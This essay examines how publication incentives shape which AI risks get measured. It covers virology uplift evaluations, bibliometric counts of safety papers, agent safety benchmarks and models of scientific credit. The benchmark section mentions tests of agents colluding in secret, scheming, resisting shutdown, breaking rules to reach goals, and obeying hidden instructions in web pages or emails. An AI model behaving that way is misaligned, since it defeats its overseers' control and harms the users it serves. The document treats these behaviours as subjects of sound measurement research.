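# How publication incentives shape which AI risks get measured

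## How AI risks are measured and where the results appear

AI risks are the ways artificial intelligence systems could cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, sorts them into malicious use (a criminal writes malware with a model's help), malfunctions (a model gives false medical advice) and systemic risks (many people lose work at once). Companies, universities, governments and non-profit groups test AI systems for some of these risks much more than for others.

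Publication incentives, the rewards and penalties that come with making a result public, may be part of the reason. The main reward is credit, in the form of citations, jobs, grants and reputation. Projects also differ in publishability, the chance that finished work is accepted and released in a form that earns its researchers credit. If researchers choose projects partly for their publishability, a risk that is slow to study or awkward to write about may get less testing than its seriousness deserves.

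A risk can be measured without the public seeing the result. A government team may test a model for months and report only to ministers. Someone who counted papers would miss that work and might wrongly conclude that nobody had measured the risk.

### Kinds of measurement

An evaluation is a systematic test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or causes when people use it. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause large-scale harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks. One such evaluation question is whether a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, helps a novice with virology laboratory work. The fear is that an untrained person could learn to produce a dangerous virus. This question makes a good running example because researchers have studied it in many ways.

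A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. A virology benchmark might be a list of questions about failed experiments. Once leading models all score near the top, the benchmark is saturated and no longer distinguishes between them.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. A virologist might spend a day trying to talk a model into giving advice that its developer trained it to refuse. Unlike a fixed list of questions, red-teamers can adapt to the system they are testing. But Bengio and colleagues warn that red-teamers may need special access to the model, and that finding nothing does not show that the risk is low.

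In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model. Unlike a benchmark, the study involves human participants, which matters because a model may know a great deal about viruses and still be of little use to someone who cannot tell which of its answers are wrong.

An audit is a formal review, by the company or an outsider, of a system's performance and effects or of the company's compliance with rules. An audit of a deployed system, one the public already uses, could check whether a chatbot's filters catch dangerous virology requests in ordinary traffic. The auditor would need the company's logs to do this.

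Finally, an incident record collects documented cases in which AI caused harm. It works well for frequent harms such as fraud, but it is a poor guide to virology risks because the feared event is rare and severe. An empty record could mean that a model is safe or that nobody has yet misused a dangerous one.

### A quiz, a written plan and a laboratory

The best-known virology quiz is the Virology Capabilities Test. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, developed it with the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit. Its questions cover practical laboratory problems. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* contrasts it with an older benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which covers conceptual knowledge.

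*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used a format in which each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model must pick out all the true ones. Someone who guessed by tossing a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question entirely right one time in 16, and a ten-statement question one time in 1,024. Experts provided the human baseline, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and permission to consult anything except colleagues and language models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the full number of questions as 279, so at that pace one expert answer to each would take about 70 to 140 hours.

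Scores on "the virology quiz" are not always based on the same questions. Beam's developer ran only the text questions and left out the 172 that need images. OpenAI used 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, including those with images, in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

*Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes a method for testing how well a model can write a scientific plan, which they developed at the UK government's AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). The model receives a broad goal, such as recovering a respiratory virus from its genetic material, and writes step-by-step instructions, a task that would take a human expert several hours. Experts write a marking scheme from 0 to 10 in which each level includes every requirement of the levels below. A plan that scores under 5 lacks something essential and would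 fail if anyone followed it. A second language model marks each plan ten times, and the median is its score. Human experts then check a sample of the plans that passed. In a worked example about genetically modified petunias, the experts marked down more than 70% of the plans they reviewed, mostly because the automatic grading had been too loose on one requirement.

An uplift study can use the same marking scheme. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute had non-experts write virus-recovery plans, some with a model and some with only the internet, and tested selected model-written plans in a real laboratory to see whether the scores were meaningful. Uplift studies can also use quizzes. Zhang and colleagues had ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answer biology questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without.

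*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested laboratory work, which quizzes and plans do not. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. They got safety training and a four-hour course on language models, but no protocols, and they had to pick their supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. To pass the cell task, for instance, a participant had to keep a culture going through three rounds of transfer, with at least 85% of the cells alive in the last two. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them.

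Working with a harmless virus was a proxy task, a safe task that researchers test in place of a similar dangerous one. The team kept the trial's five tasks biologically unconnected so that nobody assembled a whole project. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would. So even the most realistic of the three methods does not fully reproduce the danger. The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) points out that its results also combine how much the model can do with how good the participants are at getting it to help.

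A laboratory trial leaves a detailed record. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to work out at which step participants had gone wrong, which a pass-or-fail result cannot show.

The demands of the methods differ roughly as follows. The money figures are METR's, and the one for the quiz is an estimate.

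| | Quiz | Graded written plan | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Expert effort up front, then quick to rerun on each new model | Several rounds of revising the marking scheme for each task, then quick to rerun | Eight weeks of sessions, after long preparation |
| People | Question writers, and experts for the human yardstick | A few specialists per task, plus expert checkers | Four staff for over a year; 153 paid novices |
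| Permission | Access to questions that SecureBio keeps private | A decision about which task details are safe to release | Ethics board, biosafety committee, participants' consent, and an advisory board's approval to publish |
| Cost | About $0.4 million to build | Little per run | $1.9 million |

Smaller trials are possible. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with Los Alamos National Laboratory staff who had never done this kind of laboratory work. But it warns that these studies are hard to do well and can take months to plan.

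### Where results appear

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, where reviewers accept or reject full papers on a yearly timetable. Journals matter more in biology and the social sciences and usually take longer. Many authors avoid the wait by posting a preprint, a paper put online before or without peer review.

The same study can appear in several of these outlets. Zhang and colleagues posted their study as a preprint in February 2026 and also presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Hong and colleagues posted theirs on 18 February 2026, about six months after the last laboratory session. METR published its lessons from the trial the next day, and Active Site, which ran the trial, summarised it for a general audience in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* Counting each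 of these three publications as a separate study would count the same experiment three times.

A system card, which some companies call a model card or technical report, is the report a company publishes with a model to describe how it was tested and the results. System cards often include virology quiz scores, in a few paragraphs among dozens of other tests. Institutes publish reports under their own names. Sometimes one body pays for a study and another runs it. For example, the AI Security Institute commissioned the non-profit RAND to run a trial of cyberattack skills with 157 participants, which RAND published as *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*.

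Some results are shared in private briefings. The AI Security Institute began testing models in November 2023 and had tested more than 30 by December 2025, when it published its first overview of trends. Until then, it had shared results mainly inside government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The public overview still leaves out the details of high-risk tasks, which might help attackers, a problem specialists call an information hazard.

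### What evaluators gain from publishing

Academics get direct credit for publishing. A paper at a respected conference carries their names, other researchers cite it, and hiring and grant committees count it. A private briefing to a ministry does little to help a doctoral student get a job, even if the ministry finds it useful.

Company employees work under different pressures. A test is first-party if the developer runs it on its own model and third-party if anyone else does. First-party tests help the company decide whether to release the model, and the system card shows customers, regulators and rivals that the company checked for risks. The employer gets most of the benefit and decides which results to publish. Employees can still earn credit for themselves by writing research papers, if the company allows it.

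Government testers publish to inform readers and for professional reasons. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says its overview is meant to cut through hype and misinformation. Pencharz and colleagues released their grading method partly to get criticism and new ideas from other researchers. But government testers can do much of their job without publishing, since ministers and companies can act on confidential results.

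For a non-profit evaluator, publishing is closer to necessary for survival. It has no model to sell and no official powers, so it depends on being read by decision-makers and funders. In one post, METR said it valued the laboratory trial partly because the trial led several people to revise their estimates of the risk, and also advertised jobs at Active Site. The trial's funders included Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Both had a representative on the advisory board that approved publication.

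Real teams mix these types. Zhang and colleagues came from SecureBio, two universities and the company Scale AI, so their paper had to satisfy several sets of motives.

### The causal question

Publication incentives affect how a risk is measured if different rewards would lead researchers to measure it more, or in a different way. Suppose that hiring committees and funders began to treat one laboratory trial as worth several benchmark papers. If more teams then ran trials, the old rewards had been holding trials back. If the number of trials barely changed, something other than the rewards had been limiting them.

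The simplest of the four main rival explanations for uneven coverage is that people may test most for the risks they consider most serious. Hong and colleagues note that AI companies and governments name biological misuse among the most important emerging risks, which could explain much of the virology testing even if career incentives played no part. If so, unpublished testing should follow the same priorities as published testing, because people would worry about the same risks whether or not they published a paper.

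Technical feasibility is harder to separate from the rewards. The slow effects of chatbots on society can't be scored against an answer key, as a quiz can. METR also observes that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, while a careful trial takes many weeks; four new leading models came out during this one. Trials aren't always more expensive than quizzes. LAB-Bench, a popular set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million by METR's figures, which is more than the trial. A quiz can be rerun cheaply on every new model, but METR replies that much of this advantage disappears when models outgrow the quiz within months. METR thinks the main shortage is of people who can run a trial, especially skilled organisers. That seems to be a problem of feasibility, but academic credit goes mainly to authors and ideas, and organisers might be less scarce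 if their work earned more of it.

Access to models and data is a third possible explanation. An outsider cannot audit a chatbot without its logs. The trial used models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, which an outside team could hardly arrange without the developers' help. Where access is the obstacle, we would expect company staff to measure things that academics do not, and better rewards for academics would change little until they had access.

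Finally, law affects which risks get measured. Rules on pathogens and human subjects limit what a laboratory may do, and privacy law limits who may read users' conversations. Law can also require a company to test for a risk it would otherwise have ignored. In either case, coverage should change when the rules do, even if the rewards for publishing stay the same.

The explanations also reinforce one another. Researchers judge which risks matter partly by reading what others have published, and programmers build tools for popular benchmarks first, which makes those benchmarks even easier to run. If a risk seems neglected today because it is hard to measure, the difficulty may exist partly because researchers got little credit for trying to measure it years earlier.

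## Which risks the published papers cover

Bibliometrics, the study of research by counting papers, authors, citations and topics, gives a rough picture of which AI risks researchers write about. Two teams made large counts of conference papers in 2026. Both found hundreds of papers on how to look inside AI models or train them to behave well, but almost none on biological weapons.

### Two counts of conference papers

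In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) studied the main-track papers that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general, three cover language technology, and three cover ethics and society. Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort 69,290 papers, by title and abstract, into AI safety, AI ethics, reliability and general machine learning. They then used a second model, with longer instructions, to recheck the likely safety and ethics papers and remove those in which the concern was only a side note. That left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when they overtook ethics papers.

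The other team built an online tracker of papers from three machine-learning conferences: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). It covers 2019 to 2026, except NeurIPS 2026. Here too a language model used titles and abstracts to classify the papers, and it labelled 2,328 of 55,794 as safety papers.

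Both teams assigned each safety paper one main topic. The table lists the six largest topics that appear in both counts, then four that relate directly to catastrophic risk.

| Main topic | What the researchers do | Silva and Oduro | Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 761 (34.9%) | 657 (28.2%) |
| Red-teaming | Provoke harmful behaviour to find weaknesses | 422 (19.3%) | 286 (12.3%) |
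| Alignment training | Train models to behave as intended | 398 (18.2%) | 457 (19.6%) |
| Adversarial robustness | Help models withstand inputs designed to make them fail | 127 (5.8%) | 298 (12.8%) |
| Safeguards | Build filters and other protections | 124 (5.7%) | 199 (8.5%) |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise models on work that people cannot easily check | 113 (5.2%) | 164 (7.0%) |
| Scheming and deception | Study models that mislead their overseers | 14 (0.6%) | 34 (1.5%) |
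| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether models could help cause large-scale harm | 11 (0.5%) | 55 (2.4%) |
| Control | Limit the damage a model could do even if it tried | 2 (0.1%) | 9 (0.4%) |
| Biorisk | Study biological threats | 1 (under 0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |
| All other topics | | 209 (9.6%) | 166 (7.1%) |

Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers Silva and Oduro studied and 60% of those in the tracker. Interpretability and related work fell from 56% of Silva and Oduro's set in 2020 to about a third in 2025, as researchers turned to attacking and constraining chatbots.

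Much of this research does not measure a risk. A new method for reading a model's internal workings may help others assess the model later, but the paper presenting it need not include an estimate of how likely or how bad any harm is. Only 115 of Silva and Oduro's safety papers, about 5%, have evaluation or auditing as their main topic. Of these, 91 test for harmful or untrustworthy behaviour in general, 13 are about audits and 11 are dangerous-capability evaluations. Red-teaming papers also involve testing, though the purpose of many is to present a new attack.

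### Why the counts differ

Silva and Oduro counted 2,182 safety papers, of which 28 (1.3%) covered control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations or biorisk. In the tracker, these four topics account for 101 of 2,328 papers (4.3%). Dangerous-capability evaluations make up 44 of the 73-paper difference.

The choice of conferences probably explains only a little. Silva and Oduro included three ethics conferences, but just 63 of their safety papers came from them. The three language conferences may matter more, since their papers could focus more on other topics.

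The years covered matter more. The tracker has 999 safety papers from 2026, 43% of its total, and Silva and Oduro left that year out because some proceedings were not yet available. The tracker team says there were almost no papers on dangerous capabilities and scheming at first, and that the number has grown since.

Still, a change between years would have to be very steep to explain the whole gap. For ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2020 to 2025, Silva and Oduro list 40,885 papers and the tracker 41,114, so the teams must have classified mostly the same papers. Silva and Oduro found at most 28 on the four topics. If the tracker's classifier had labeled these papers the same way, at least 73 of its 101 papers on those topics would come from 2019 or 2026. It found only nine safety papers of any kind from 2019, so at least 64 would have to come from 2026. Those 64 would be about 6% of that year's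 safety papers, compared with at most 2% in the six years before. Such a jump is possible, but the classifiers' rules probably explain part of the difference.

The rules did differ in ways that would have this effect. Silva and Oduro's list of topics includes "harm and trustworthiness evaluations", with 91 papers, and the tracker's does not. The tracker's classifier had to put general evaluation papers under another topic, and dangerous-capability evaluation may often have been the closest fit. Silva and Oduro also dropped 990 of their 3,172 candidate safety papers at the second stage. Red-teaming and adversarial robustness have very different shares in the two counts but together make up 25% of each, which also suggests that the boundaries between topics differed.

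The one-topic rule also affects the smallest counts. A paper that tests whether a chatbot will give advice about a pathogen could go under biorisk, dangerous capabilities, red-teaming or safeguards. Silva and Oduro counted only one paper with biorisk as its main topic, but papers they listed under other topics may also touch on biology.

To check their labels, Silva and Oduro had a model from a different family, Gemma 4, classify samples of the same papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The models agreed 85% of the time on whether the concern was more than a side note, but kappa was only 0.46. Most papers passed that test, so two models would often agree by chance. Gwet's AC1, which is more reliable when labels are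 lopsided, was 0.79.

The models agreed on topics 85% of the time (kappa 0.83), but the test compared only seven broad groups. Biorisk and dangerous-capability evaluations are in the same group, so the test does not show how reliably a model distinguishes them. With counts as low as 1, 2 and 11, a few wrong labels would change the result a lot. One author reviewed 131 labels on which the models disagreed and sided with the study's own labels in 96 cases. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, though both could be wrong. The tracker team instead published the classifier's reasoning for every safety paper so that readers can look for mistakes.

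The two counts share most of their machine-learning papers, and both teams used DeepSeek models and nearly identical definitions of the four classes, so the counts do not independently confirm each other. But the shortage of papers on catastrophic risks does not depend on fine distinctions. Even by the higher count, the four topics make up less than 5% of safety papers and about one in 550 of all papers the three conferences accepted.

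### What counts as a safety paper

AI safety has no main journal and no standard category in research databases. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research-data project at Georgetown University, so had to write its own definition, as its *How we define AI safety tools* explains. Other teams have also written their own definitions, and they differ widely on which topic is the biggest.

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, found eight groups of papers relevant to AI safety, based on which papers cite one another. The groups held 15,197 papers, and the largest was almost entirely about adversarial examples, such as a stop sign with stickers that make a computer read it as a speed limit sign. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two databases in November 2023 for terms such as "safe" and "robust", and read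 383 papers in full. The most common risk in those papers was noise and outliers, which are errors and oddities in data that cause a system to fail. *Brainrot* (2026) counted more than 2,000 papers on AI safety at leading conferences in 2025, about 12% of the papers there. Their main topics were discrimination and "information hazards", which in lists of this kind usually means models revealing private or sensitive information.

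Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found 2,874 pure safety papers and 2,959 pure ethics papers at twelve conferences. They selected papers by keyword, then had a language model check them. Silva and Oduro could match many of these papers to their own set. Among the matched papers, their classifier also classified 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers as ethics, but only 27% of their safety papers as safety. It put most of the remaining safety papers under reliability or general machine learning. Unlike Silva and Oduro, Roytburg and Miller had counted work on robustness and uncertainty as safety.

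The most contested choice is how to classify research on bias. Silva and Oduro set their classifier to count work on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper studied it mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. They deliberately took this narrow definition of safety from AI companies' safety frameworks, the policies that set out which dangers would make a company add protections or hold back a model. Most of these frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI but have no threshold for discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions. Silva and Oduro accept that research on race counts as ethics partly because of how they defined the categories.

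They argue that the definition itself is unjust. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats a white, wealthy man as the model of all humanity. In their view, people in AI safety repeat this mistake when they call a harm a catastrophe if it would reach that man but bias if it falls on Black people. They point out that researchers have documented harm to Black people from AI systems in health care, hiring and speech recognition, but mainly class it as bias and publish it as ethics.

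To avoid relying on their own labels, they use three other measures:

- **Race in safety papers.** Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race, 6 of them only in passing, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities.
- **Vocabulary.** Of the 254 papers in either field that deal substantially with race, only 3 describe racial harm in the language of safety. Some papers found that filters for toxic language worked badly for speakers of African American English, and even these described the problem as one of ethics.
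- **Place of publication.** Three ethics conferences published 55% of the papers on race, although they account for only 2.5% of all the papers in the study.

The measure of race in safety papers depends more on the classifier than the authors suggest. If the classifier labels papers on racial bias as ethics, few can remain among the safety papers. The evidence on vocabulary is better, but researchers may write "bias" because it is the usual technical word, not because they consider the harm less serious. The evidence on where papers are published depends least on labels, and it shows that people who attend only the large machine-learning conferences will come across little research on race.

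Silva and Oduro found 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination and 28 on the four catastrophic topics, so we cannot conclude that researchers measure discrimination less than catastrophic risks. A safety label may, however, affect who acts on the research. If a company's framework has no threshold for discrimination, papers that find discrimination will not trigger the framework's protections, however many there are.

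Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of co-author links were between people in the same camp, safety or ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reports that only the safety papers in its sample used terms for catastrophic risk, and that effects on workers and the environment were much more prominent in the ethics papers.

### Benchmarks for AI agents

Benchmark counts show more directly which risks get measured, because a benchmark is a tool for testing. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 benchmarks that appeared between April 2023 and March 2026. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser or email account. The paper's coverage matrix records which of ten risks each benchmark was mainly designed to test and which it touched on in passing.

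Nine benchmarks mainly test risks that arise when several agents interact, such as secret collusion. Seven test attacks on an agent's memory. Six cover autonomy and six cover privacy. Five cover hidden instructions in web pages or emails, and five cover mistakes in using tools. Four test whether agents carry out harmful requests, four test whether they break rules to reach a goal, and three test dangers in an agent's surroundings, mostly household hazards for robots. Some benchmarks count under more than one risk. Seven touch on robustness, which here includes whether an agent behaves equally safely when someone rewords a request, but none is mainly about it.

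Li and colleagues warn that their numbers overstate the coverage. All nine multi-agent benchmarks use simulated settings with a restricted set of tools. The six benchmarks devoted entirely to memory all test deliberate attacks. None tests a more ordinary failure, in which an agent shortens its record of a long task and loses an instruction such as "ask before deleting anything".

A company also cannot fill a gap in the matrix with a good score on a different benchmark. The team ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and compared the safety rankings. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), which is no better than chance. GPT-5.4, for example, was among the safest models at refusing harmful tasks but among the worst at resisting hidden instructions. Some disagreement was likely, because the benchmarks covered three different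 risks.

The matrix also has labeling problems. One author assigned the initial labels. Three language models then checked them for errors and suggested no change in 99.1% of cases, but Li and colleagues say this figure probably overstates reliability because the models saw the existing labels. The matrix also has no separate row for biology, and PropensityBench, which includes scenarios about biological and chemical threats, appears under autonomy.

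By early 2026, five of the seven memory benchmarks had been peer reviewed, compared with two of the nine multi-agent benchmarks and one of the six on autonomy. The autonomy benchmarks include tests of scheming and resistance to shutdown, so a count of conference papers would leave out much of the testing for these behaviours. All six autonomy benchmarks were recent, and some may have been waiting for reviews.

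### Research and reported incidents

Published papers can also be compared with records of actual harm. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) compiled 54,386 incidents from news reports and existing incident databases, the largest collection discussed here. They filtered hundreds of millions of articles by keyword, used a language model to find those describing a specific AI incident, and grouped reports of the same event. Another model then labelled each incident by type of risk.

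The most common label was lack of capability or robustness, at 19.8%. A combined category for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm was second at 18.2%, followed by fraud and targeted manipulation at 11.8% and false or misleading information at 11.1%. Security weaknesses in AI systems made up 9.1%, and breaches of privacy 5.9%.

Comparing these shares with the research shares can't show, for instance, that fraud gets too little study, because the incident labels describe harms, whereas most topics in the conference counts are methods. Interpretability research might help prevent several kinds of harm, but no incident would be labelled "interpretability". Neither of Silva and Oduro's topic lists has a category for fraud, so a paper about AI scams would be counted under another heading. RiskNet's combined category also makes it impossible to separate biological weapons from ordinary hacking.

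The incident shares also reflect what newspapers print. About two-thirds of the reports on specific events came from one commercial collection of negative Chinese news about AI, and most of the rest came from an English-language archive. Zhang, Ye and colleagues warn that their counts describe media coverage, not all the harm that AI does. A fake video of a celebrity is easy to report, but someone turned down for a job by an algorithm may never find out that an algorithm was involved. The labelling model also made errors. In tests on detailed risk types, it scored 0.58 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy, and 0.37 when rare types counted as much as common ones. People may also disagree about such labels. Expert reviewers for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) first classified incidents separately to see how often they agreed.

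Even a perfect record of past incidents would not show how researchers should divide their time. It would miss rare disasters, such as an engineered pandemic, and would include few incidents for risks that earlier research had already brought under control. Some common harms may also need better policing or consumer protection more than further machine-learning research.

The comparison is most useful for robustness. Failures of capability or robustness were the most common type of incident in the news, and noisy data was the most common topic in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, which mostly covered older kinds of AI. Yet Li and colleagues found no benchmark mainly about the robustness of agents. Many of the reported failures must have involved simpler systems, so their share of incidents does not measure the danger from agents. It does weaken the argument that nobody has built such a benchmark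 because the problem is unimportant.

### Work that conference counts miss

Conference counts leave out preprints unless a conference later accepts them. Roytburg and Miller excluded them deliberately, partly because preprints have not passed peer review and partly because many later appear at a conference and would be counted twice. These are good reasons for a count of conference papers, but the result is a poor guide to fast-moving research. For example, Hong and colleagues released their eight-week laboratory trial with novices, one of the most thorough tests of biological risk so far, as a preprint.

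Other ways of collecting papers have different gaps. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database that began with about 350 papers. Its developer found roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of them and had Anthropic's model Claude select those on safety. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers, including preprints, but it favours work connected to the first 350 and misses most blog posts. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers blog posts, and its team tried to include early ideas, but they admit that they "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which someone could already write a paper. If people choose which risks to study partly by what they can publish, even a broad review of public work will tend to miss the projects they passed over.

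Both large conference counts also seem to leave out NeurIPS's separate track for datasets and benchmarks, which is especially important for measurement. Silva and Oduro excluded it. The tracker evidently did too, at least for 2023, because its total for that year is exactly the same as theirs for the same three conferences, at 6,619 papers. Some researchers who built a new test of a dangerous capability may have published it there, where neither team would have counted it.

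The counts also exclude system cards and institute reports, so companies' virology scores and the AI Security Institute's tests appear only if someone also turns them into a conference paper. The gap is probably larger for biology and cyberattacks than for interpretability, because companies and governments do much of the testing for those two risks and have reasons to keep the details private.

Unpublished tests are the hardest to account for, because a count of accepted papers leaves out both the submissions that reviewers rejected and the results that companies kept to themselves. The single biorisk paper in Silva and Oduro's count could mean that few academics work on the subject, that they submit their work to biology journals, that reviewers reject it, or that they withhold it for safety reasons. The remedy would differ in each case, and researchers would need records of submissions,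 grants and private tests to tell which explanations apply.

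## How credit and citations draw researchers to the same measurements

Academics may choose not to study a serious risk because another subject offers a better chance of credit. Computer scientists, philosophers and economists have built mathematical models of that choice. The desire for credit crowds researchers onto the same few problems in some of these models but spreads them out in others.

### A model of credit

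In *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, Kleinberg and Oren (2011) modeled a community of researchers who each pick one project. Each project has an importance, w, which is its value to society if it succeeds, and a probability, p, that any one researcher who tries it will succeed. Researchers who succeed at the same project share the credit equally, but society gains nothing more from a second success.

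Suppose k equally able researchers work on a project. The chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Together they can expect credit of w times that chance, and each can expect an equal share:

expected credit per researcher = w(1 − (1 − p)^k) / k

In this example, which uses invented numbers, four researchers each choose between an easy measurement, such as a quiz for language models, and a hard one, such as a laboratory trial. Both have an importance of 10, but each researcher has a 50% chance of getting a usable result from the easy one and only a 20% chance from the hard one. The table shows the credit each researcher would expect for each way the four could split between the two measurements. The total value always uses the true importance of 10, even where the credit is higher or lower.

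| Number on easy / hard | Credit each, easy | Credit each, hard | Hard, with credit raised to 17 | Hard, with the 17 halved | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 0 | 2.34 | – | – | – | 9.4 |
| 3 / 1 | 2.92 | 2.00 | 3.40 | 1.70 | 10.8 |
| 2 / 2 | 3.75 | 1.80 | 3.06 | 1.53 | 11.1 |
| 1 / 3 | 5.00 | 1.63 | 2.77 | 1.38 | 9.9 |
| 0 / 4 | – | 1.48 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 5.9 |

All four will choose the easy measurement. Each expects 2.34 in credit there, while anyone who switched to the hard one alone would expect 2.0. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody can do better by changing course alone. The total value is 9.4, but it would be 11.1 if two people worked on each measurement. The total falls short because the fourth person on the easy measurement raises its expected value by only about 0.6 but receives 2.34 in credit, mostly taken from the other three.

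Suppose that funders and hiring committees start to reward the hard measurement as if its importance were 17. One researcher moves to it because their credit rises from 2.34 to 3.40. A second follows because theirs rises slightly, from 2.92 to 3.06. A third would drop from 3.75 to 2.77, so the movement stops at the efficient split. But the bonus has to be about the right size. If the hard measurement is credited at between about 12 and 16, only one person moves. Above about 23, a third moves too and the total value falls to 9.9. Real funders would have to guess all of these numbers.

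Next, suppose the researchers have only a 50% chance of being allowed to publish a result from the hard measurement. The expected credit falls from 17 to 8.5. Each of the two researchers on it now expects 1.53 and could get 2.92 by going back to the easy measurement. Once one has left, the other expects 1.70 by staying and 2.34 by rejoining the rest. Both leave, and the total value drops back to 9.4. To keep them, each published result would have to earn a credit of about 34. The loss is the same even if an unpublished result would have been as useful to a government as a published one, because the researchers leave before anyone gets a result.

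If the credit had stayed at 10, though, halving it would have changed nothing, because nobody was working on the hard measurement. So a shortage of published work on a dangerous subject does not by itself show that limits on publication caused it, since the subject may already have been unattractive to researchers.

Kleinberg and Oren also found that unequal credit between people can help. Suppose that whenever several researchers succeed, the most famous of them gets all the credit. In the example, the most famous researcher chooses the easy measurement and expects 5.0. The second most famous gets credit there only if the first fails, but still expects 2.5, compared with 2.0 for the hard measurement. The third would expect only 1.25 from the easy measurement and so chooses the hard one, as does the fourth, who expects 1.6. This is the efficient split, and it is reached without changing the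 credit for either project. Sociologists call the tendency of famous scientists to collect extra credit the Matthew effect. It may be efficient here, but it sends the most junior researchers to the work most likely to fail.

*Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) notes that Kleinberg and Oren found whole classes of cases in which no adjustment to credit produces the best division of labour. If credit is shared equally, the harm from leaving it unadjusted is limited, because the best possible division is never worth more than twice what self-interested researchers achieve. In the example, it is worth 18% more.

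### When competition spreads researchers out

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) argued that ambition could be good for science. He described chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule and have two methods to choose from. If each chemist simply picks the more promising method, they all pick the same one and have no alternative if it fails. Chemists who want a prize instead consider each method's chance of working divided by the number of people already using it, so crowding on the better method makes the other one more attractive.

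Suppose 40 chemists choose between a method with a 50% chance of working and one with a 30% chance, and each method needs only a few people to reach its full potential. High-minded chemists all choose the first method and have a 50% chance of success. Prize-seekers settle at 25 on the first method and 15 on the second, where each person has a 2% chance of the prize. If the two methods cannot both work, as Kitcher assumed for simplicity, the community's chance of finding the structure rises to close to 80%.

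The same force acts on the four researchers above, but it is too weak to move any of them. If a fifth person joined them on the easy measurement, each would expect 1.94, less than the 2.0 available on the hard one, and somebody would leave. So Kitcher doesn't really disagree with Kleinberg and Oren about the mechanism. As a field grows, researchers should gradually move to harder measurements, provided that newcomers reduce the credit of the people already working on the easy ones.

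In much of the work on AI, researchers who get the same result may not have to split the credit. Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018), in *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects*, a student report on Kleinberg and Oren's model, observe that two groups who publish similar results at about the same time do not each get half the credit, because later papers tend to cite both. If everyone who succeeds gets full credit, each of the four researchers expects 5.0 from the easy measurement, however many others choose it. The hard measurement gives an expected 3.4 when its credit is 17, so nobody switches to it. Once its credit passes 25, all four switch. No bonus then reliably divides the researchers between the two measurements, and Carmon and colleagues show that the waste can grow without limit as the community grows.

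Giving everyone full credit is an extreme assumption, as they acknowledge, but it seems closer to how benchmarks work than splitting credit equally. Twenty teams can each test a new method on the same benchmark and publish a separate paper.

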